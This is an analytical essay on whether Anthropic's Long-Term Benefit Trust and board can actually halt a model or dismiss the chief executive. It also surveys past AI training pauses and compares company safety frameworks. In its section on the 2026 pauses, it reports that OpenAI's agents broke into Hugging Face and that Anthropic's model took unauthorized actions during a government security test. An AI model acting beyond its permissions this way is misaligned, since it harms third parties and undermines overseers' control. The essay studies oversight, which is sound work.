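Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted more than public benefit status, which does not make directors answerable to outsiders whom a new system might harm. Anthropic therefore let people with no financial stake elect some of the directors.

John Morley, a Yale law professor, and several co-authors describe the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees pursue a stated aim rather than serve particular beneficiaries. An ordinary trust's beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them. Since this trust has no beneficiaries, its founding agreement allows enforcement by the company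 and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the equity for long enough.

The trust was slow to use its rights. It chose its first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in 2024. By 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, and Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February. On April 14 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, bringing its directors to four. Kreps resigned on May 22.

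Reports conflict on how many directors the trust has elected because some count the seats it may fill and others count the people in them. On October 7, the LessWrong user loops (2026) counted three elected directors in *Anthropic's corporate structure*: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say who had elected him, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. The trust had not yet replaced Kreps on the board. There was also a vacancy among the trustees, which is easy to confuse with the empty board seat.

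On this count, trust-elected directors held a board majority for little more than five weeks between the trust's creation in 2023 and early October 2026. In late October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) still described the majority as something the trust would eventually get. The trust had the legal right to a majority by then, but it had left one of its own seats empty for more than four months.

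### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trust had four of its five trustees when the company went public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The trustees choose new members by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee.

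Anthropic (2026) calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They can't dismiss the chief executive or halt a model themselves. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but it can do so only if the directors it elects are willing to stop them.

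The trustees have some ways to learn about danger early. Under the certificate in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops assumes the purpose was to give the trust time to act through its directors.

The trust also has a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to go ahead with a model, and had to share their decision with the board and the trust before acting on it. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, reports that the trust can now ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, approves the reviewers and receives safety briefings. Boeing's directors had nothing like this after the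 first 737 MAX crash. But the trust's rights here are rights to be informed, and the trustees would still need directors to act on what they learned.

The trustees could also object publicly. They contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and the company plans to publish a new report every year. A trustee who thought the board was ignoring a danger could say so in the commentary, though an annual report would usually come too late to affect a release.

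The board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Neither is an AI specialist, unlike Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano on the OpenAI Foundation's committee. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but Anthropic has published no rule that gives its committee that power. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic leave such decisions to its board.

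### The seat that employees may decide

Zinner describes an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats. The nominating and governance committee can reportedly reject the trust's choice for this seat or block the trust from removing the director who holds it. The question then goes to a vote of the employees, who hold the Class E shares.

Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company's nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company," in which one holder has most of the power to elect directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. That power therefore allows Amodei, a founder, to help decide whether to accept the trust's candidates. The committee has other members, so she may not be able to refuse a candidate alone.

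If the rule has been reported accurately, the trust is sure of choosing only three of the seven directors, and the founders, if united, are sure of choosing another three. When the two sides disagree about the remaining seat, the employees decide who fills it, and the side they support gets a majority of the board.

There are good reasons to give employees this vote. They know much more about the models than the trustees do, and many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission. They could protect a director whom the trustees wanted to remove for a bad reason. A vote would also do far less damage than a mass resignation threat like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023.

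However, most employees have a large financial interest in the company's success, and nearly all work for the executives the board may need to overrule. A vote among thousands of people is also slow and hard to keep secret. If the committee objected, the trust could not quietly replace a wavering director in the week before an emergency stop.

### Who can overrule the trust

Critics worried from the start that the trust had less power than it seemed. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not publish the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a widely discussed forum post, argues that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It adds that a trust meant to oppose people with enormous incentives could easily be weak, even if its designers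 were sincere.

loops read the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by October 7. A separate voting agreement, which may limit whom the trust can choose as directors, was also unpublished.

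The listing changed who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Stokel-Walker similarly reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

Amazon, Google and other investors have few votes and the founders can outvote them, so they are now much less likely to remove the trust's power once that power becomes expensive, which was the earlier worry. But the founders and employees are the most likely to resist an emergency stop. An alliance like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 could have a legal way to overrule Anthropic's trust.

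Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL reports that the board will then become staggered, with three-year terms. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should still elect a majority of the board. If the trust also lost that right, the staggered terms would slow a hostile buyer, and the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

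### If the directors dismiss the chief executive

Suppose the trust has filled all four of its seats, and the four directors decide that Dario Amodei has misled them about a dangerous model. They call a meeting, and the board votes 4–3 to dismiss him as chief executive. Four directors are a quorum under Delaware's default rules, so they could dismiss him even if the other three stayed away. The dismissal takes effect at once, but Amodei keeps his seat on the board because the trust did not elect him.

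Neither the founders nor the investors can respond by voting out the four directors, because only the trust, as the sole holder of Class T shares, can remove them without cause. In this respect, the directors are better protected than the CBS directors were against National Amusements.

Blocking the dismissal is easier before the vote. All four directors must vote for dismissal, and one of them holds the seat that needs extra approval. If that director has doubts, the trust could try to appoint someone else, but the committee could refuse and send the matter to the employees. Amodei would then know what was happening and have time to look for allies.

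An empty seat would make it even harder to dismiss the chief executive. If the trust had only three directors in place, as it did in early October, they would be one short of a quorum, and the other three could prevent a vote by not attending. If all six attended and split 3–3, the motion would fail. The certificate in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties, but not when he had a conflict of interest, as he would in a vote on his own job.

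Once the four directors have dismissed Amodei, the simplest way to bring him back is to persuade one of them to change sides. The trustees could also replace some of the four with people who would rehire him. They do not need a reason to remove most of the directors they elect, so they could act within a day if the founders persuaded them. If the trustees decide by majority, the four current trustees could split 2–2, which would leave the directors in place.

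The founders' other option is to win over the employees and overrule the trust. This would probably take longer, but the attempt alone would put pressure on the directors. Employees could sign letters and threaten to leave while preparing to vote. Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters, so employees could not vote directly to reinstate Amodei, but they might be able to help change who appoints the directors.

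An interim chief executive would also be in an awkward position, because Daniela Amodei would still be president and chair of the board, and the other founders would still have their jobs and votes. The directors could remove her from both posts, but that would turn a dispute with one person into a break with the whole founding team. To avoid a walkout like the one at Saatchi & Saatchi, the directors would need the support of some of Anthropic's founders, and four dissenting founders would be enough to prevent Amodei from controlling the Class F votes.

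### If the directors halt a model

If the same four directors left Amodei in his job but voted to halt a model's release, they would not need the trust's permission. They would also not need an explicit rule putting them in charge of releases, because the board's general authority over the business normally covers releases. But no such rule has been published, and if nobody is required to bring a release to the board for approval, the directors may have to find out about the danger and call a meeting before the model goes out.

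A vacant trust seat would matter even more in a vote on a halt than in a dismissal. With only three trust directors, the board could split 3–3 between them and the other directors. If the listed company kept the old tie-breaking rule, Amodei, as chief executive, would then decide whether to halt. He would probably not count as having a conflict of interest merely because he owns shares.

Amodei could also delay a halt after losing the vote, because his staff would have to carry it out. He could ask for time to consider its scope or offer new tests in place of a full stop, and some of these requests would be reasonable. The directors would need a reliable way to check whether the model was still in use, such as reports from engineers or outside reviewers who did not answer to him. If he openly defied them, their main remedy would be to dismiss him, which would again raise the difficulties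 of removing a founder.

The founders might also try to change the board's rules with a bylaw like the one National Amusements adopted at CBS, for example by requiring six of the seven directors to approve any halt. The trust's directors would still be a majority, but they could not order a halt on their own. Anthropic's certificate might rule this out, and the trust could argue in court that the founders were taking away a right it had been promised. Such a bylaw is still the most obvious way for holders of 50.1% of the general votes to get around directors they cannot remove.

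Investors and suppliers would find it harder to undo a halt, at least at first. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private share sale. Its contracts required it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30. At that rate, the new money alone would cover its contract payments for more than a year and a half, even with no revenue. The company would lose some financing if its suppliers objected, since $10 billion from Google was still subject to conditions and up to $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD depended on delivery milestones. But it would not face bankruptcy within weeks, as WeWork did.

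A long halt would be different. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. The company ordered that capacity expecting to have better models to sell. Several suppliers also have contractual rights if it fails to pay. Zinner points out that these rights are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

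If the founders supported a halt, anyone else would find it very hard to reverse. They elect three directors, so they would need only one of the trust's four directors to win a board vote, and stockholders could not replace the board afterwards. The founders would lose money on their stock. At $83 a share, each has about $20 billion in stock, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $2 billion. If they keep their pledge to give away 80%, only about $400 million of that would come from wealth they meant to keep.

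### The dispute over whether the trust has real power

Anthropic's supporters can reasonably argue that no other leading AI company is so well protected from its investors. OpenAI's nonprofit has similar formal power over directors, but it also owns a large stake in the company it supervises, while Anthropic's trustees hold no equity. At Meta, one person can elect the whole board. Anthropic's chief executive needs three other founders to agree before he can use the Class F votes, and even then he cannot choose most of the directors. Dividing power makes it harder for any one group, including the trustees, to take over.

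The same division also makes it harder to stop the company quickly. A board that wants to do so must keep four directors in agreement, keep the trustees' support and avoid giving the founders and employees a reason to unite. The trust has considerable formal authority, but nobody has publicly tested it against the founders' wishes. That authority may still have deterred risky releases that outsiders never heard about.

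Much of the disagreement is about the trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people to make such important choices is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees, which might have protected the mission or produced trustees who are reluctant to oppose the founders. Kahn reports that one trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a financial interest that a ban on owning shares does not remove, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was too friendly to the company while he was a trustee.

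Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' careers support this, since none of the four is mainly known for work on AI risk. Their experience could still be valuable in an emergency. Bernanke, for example, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and knows more than most AI researchers about making unpopular decisions with poor information. The trustees would need technical advice from people outside the company's management, which they might get through the reported right to approve outside reviewers.

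*What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a harsher criticism, that Anthropic's board and trust are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that competition and fundraising drive the company's decisions in practice. The complaint about opacity is the best supported, because the trust agreement was secret for at least three years. The complaint about investors' votes has become weaker since the listing, which left the founders able to outvote them. Competition remains a serious problem, because founders who believe that slowing down would let a less careful rival win may oppose a halt out of commitment to the mission.

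Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026), when discussing the OpenAI Foundation, that people designing such a structure should "imagine successors who are not as congenial." At Anthropic, the trustees' successors will gain power as the founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, directors elected by the trustees could halt a model without the founders holding a majority in general votes. Stockholders would also find it very hard to correct trustees who halted harmless models or failed to stop a dangerous one.

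## Halts and delays at AI companies and who ordered them

Since 2019, AI companies have publicly held back models or paused training for safety reasons about a dozen times. Where we know who made the decision, it was the company's management or, in a few cases, a government. Independent directors are not known to have stopped a model that executives wanted to go ahead with, although a board may have done so in private.

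### Models held back before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the model in stages and published the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Google executives refused to release a chatbot built by two of the company's leading researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had pressed for its release, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023. At least once, the executives' reason was that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two researchers left over the refusals in 2021 and founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and bring them back.

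Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022. Its leaders delayed the release, before the Long-Term Benefit Trust existed, to do more safety testing and avoid setting off a race. The race began anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and released Claude in March 2023, though it is unknown how many of those users it would have won by releasing earlier.

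Meta withheld its speech generator, Voicebox, in June 2023 because people could have misused it to imitate voices. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people in February 2024, after it produced historically inaccurate images, and took about six months to bring the feature back. Neither decision did the company much harm, since neither product was central to its business.

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that Sam Altman announced the delay, which was the second in four weeks and was meant to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released the model on August 5, less than four weeks later.

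### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI halted some of its research and training. According to OpenAI, it first blocked its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each project before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release.

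OpenAI confirmed on August 18 that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, and gave no end date. It said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but did not quantify the cost. Its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work needs.

Altman presented the pause as management's response to an emergency. He said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the investigation at the time, but OpenAI has not said that the committee ordered the pause or had to approve it.

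Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay. The company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic delayed it to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and not in response to an accident. In the announcement, quoted by the forum user StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining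 Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei begins "We recently decided" and does not specify whether "we" included the board or the trust.

The clearest halt imposed from outside a company came from the US government. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted access to OpenAI's. In 2023, Italy's data protection regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks over privacy concerns.

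The table leaves out the smaller cases.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | Who decided | Known role of board or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Release of the full GPT-2 | 9 months | Management | None |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of the first Claude | At least 6 months | Management | None |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Release of an open-weight model | Under 4 weeks | Management | None |
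| Anthropic, June 2026 | Sale of its best models | 20 days | US government | None |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run | Management | Committee oversaw the investigation |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Management | None |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Management | None |
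| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | Management | None |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested two delays, which are the closest thing to a halt ordered by directors. They are missing from the table because OpenAI has released so few details. The company decisions in the table show that a company can stop when its chief executive wants it to, but none of them was an emergency stop.

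### How staff and investors reacted

OpenAI's employees revolted when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, but many staff at AI companies welcomed the pauses of 2026. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter.

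The letter is weaker evidence about a halt at one company. A slowdown at every company would leave their competitive positions about the same, so it would threaten the value of employees' shares much less than a halt at their employer alone. The signatories also knew that their bosses agreed with them.

Some employees and former employees think the companies have done too little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

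Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the November delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The delay may not have caused the rise, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. Investors may also have thought a six-week delay was worthwhile if it avoided an accident. They would probably have reacted differently if the directors had forced a halt on an unwilling chief executive, which would have suggested both a dangerous model and a fight over who ran the company.

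The delay had drawbacks for Anthropic. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and Amodei said it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

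### How much a six-week delay slows dangerous AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the November delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep improving their methods and then train a somewhat better model in January than they would have trained in November.

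Anthropic's other measure sounds smaller but may matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. The delays add up because the wait for each new model slows work on the next. But researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

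Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other, even though they roughly agree. They also measure only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to make its model harder to steal and better aligned, and if that work succeeds, it could reduce risk much more than a two- or three-day delay in those capabilities would. Lifland calls the measures a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

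### Why one company's halt may cost it more than it helps

A company that stops alone takes the whole loss, while its competitors keep working. If five equally advanced companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 5%, and a six-week halt by one of them lowers that year's total to about 4.9%. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it by stopping for six weeks, and may lose the lead to a less careful competitor.

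Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue, without numbers, that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer." A summary published by Fudan University describes a proposal to solve this problem. Leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, under the same conditions, and only if each could verify that the others had stopped.

The illustration assumes that every company is equally dangerous all the time. In July 2026 the immediate danger came from OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI could reduce it by pausing their training, whatever its competitors did. A halt therefore benefits the public more when the danger comes from one company's systems than when it comes from the field's general progress.

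One company's restraint can also spread to others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that responsible companies attract talented people, which pushes competitors to copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed training pauses within about two weeks of each other, but both had just had accidents, so this is weak evidence that one copied the other. Altman said OpenAI would act alone until the field agreed on shared standards, according to the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

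Executives can argue against any halt by saying that competitors would gain ground, and directors will find this hard to rebut because they usually know less than executives do about how far ahead the company is.

### What companies' safety policies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each. Two researchers did the scoring and two others reviewed it. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and OpenAI had 33%. The median was 18%.

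OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Under OpenAI's policy, the board may reverse management's decisions. Anthropic's board received safety reports but had no designated risk committee. On the separate criterion of having an oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% because of its trust, and ten companies scored zero.

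OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50% for a clear commitment to stop development if their safeguards were inadequate, and no company scored higher. xAI's policy says only that it "may" shut a system down, and Meta's applies only if its model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies also let them take competitors into account. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another company had already built an equally dangerous model without them. If a director wanted to halt such a model, opponents could cite the company's own safety policy.

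Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored what companies wrote, not what the companies did or whether their procedures were any good. That caveat matters for Naver, which scored 90% for board oversight but 10% overall. The review is also out of date for Anthropic, which replaced the reviewed policy in February 2026 and has since set up a safety and risk committee. OpenAI scored far higher than Anthropic for board oversight, but when both companies paused training in 2026, neither said that its directors had ordered it.

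### Whether corporate structure changes what companies do

Lévesque's November 2026 report compares the conduct as well as the documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is an ordinary for-profit company. She finds that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest." She attributes this to the high cost of advanced AI, which means every developer has to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

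Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal structure, because they also differ in age, wealth and leadership. OpenAI's changes of structure allow a comparison over time, but the industry changed just as much over the same years. Lévesque's conclusion is also worded very strongly. OpenAI's summer pause delayed its research at what it called great cost, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after her report came out. A defender of her view could reply that an accident had forced OpenAI's pause and that Anthropic's delay did not hurt the share price. Refuting her would require an example of a company that gave up a great deal of money for safety when it could easily have avoided doing so.

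### What would count as proof that someone can stop a company

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test in *Who Can Say No?* for any company that claims someone can stop its models. The company should give four things:

- the name of the person who owns the decision, not just a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will
- a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
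- a stop that the company has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that it has done neither

They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, because a good challenge can make a stop unnecessary.

OpenAI's summer pause meets only part of this standard. The company stopped work and published dates and some figures, including the 30-minute limit for resolving the most serious alerts. But it published its account under the company's name and did not say who ordered the pause or how many decisions changed because someone objected.

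The public record on the Safety and Security Committee is somewhat more detailed. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, its oversight powers began in September 2024, and it has requested two delays. But the public does not know which models the delays concerned or how long they lasted, and nobody outside the company has reported seeing the committee test its power to halt a release.

Anthropic's November delay comes closest to meeting the four conditions. Amodei put his name to it and gave the months and the minimum length, and the company stopped the work. But Amodei is the chief executive, the person an independent board would most need the power to overrule. A company could therefore meet all four conditions even if its directors had no real authority, unless outsiders asked specifically who could stop a model over the chief executive's objection. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown publicly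 that its directors have done this.

Rosenbacke and colleagues partly accept the objection that an unused power may still deter. They point out that bank supervisors use their milder powers about a thousand times for every use of the strongest one, and that banks heed a warning only if they believe an order could follow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a committee is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong committee would have a 70% chance of going three years without openly halting anything, because managers would avoid provoking it, and a weak one would have a 95% chance. Three years without a halt would then be only slight evidence of weakness, and should lower the observer's probability that the committee is strong from 50% to about 42%.

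A drill would be more informative. The committee could order a halt to a minor training run without warning, while outside observers recorded how long the engineers took to comply and whether anyone tried to get around the order. If a strong committee would pass 90% of the time and a weak one 30%, a pass would raise an observer's estimate of the probability that the committee is strong from 42% to about 69%. This could reveal missing passwords, unclear instructions and managers who ignore the committee, but not how employees would behave if a real halt put their shares at risk and a competitor was offering them jobs.
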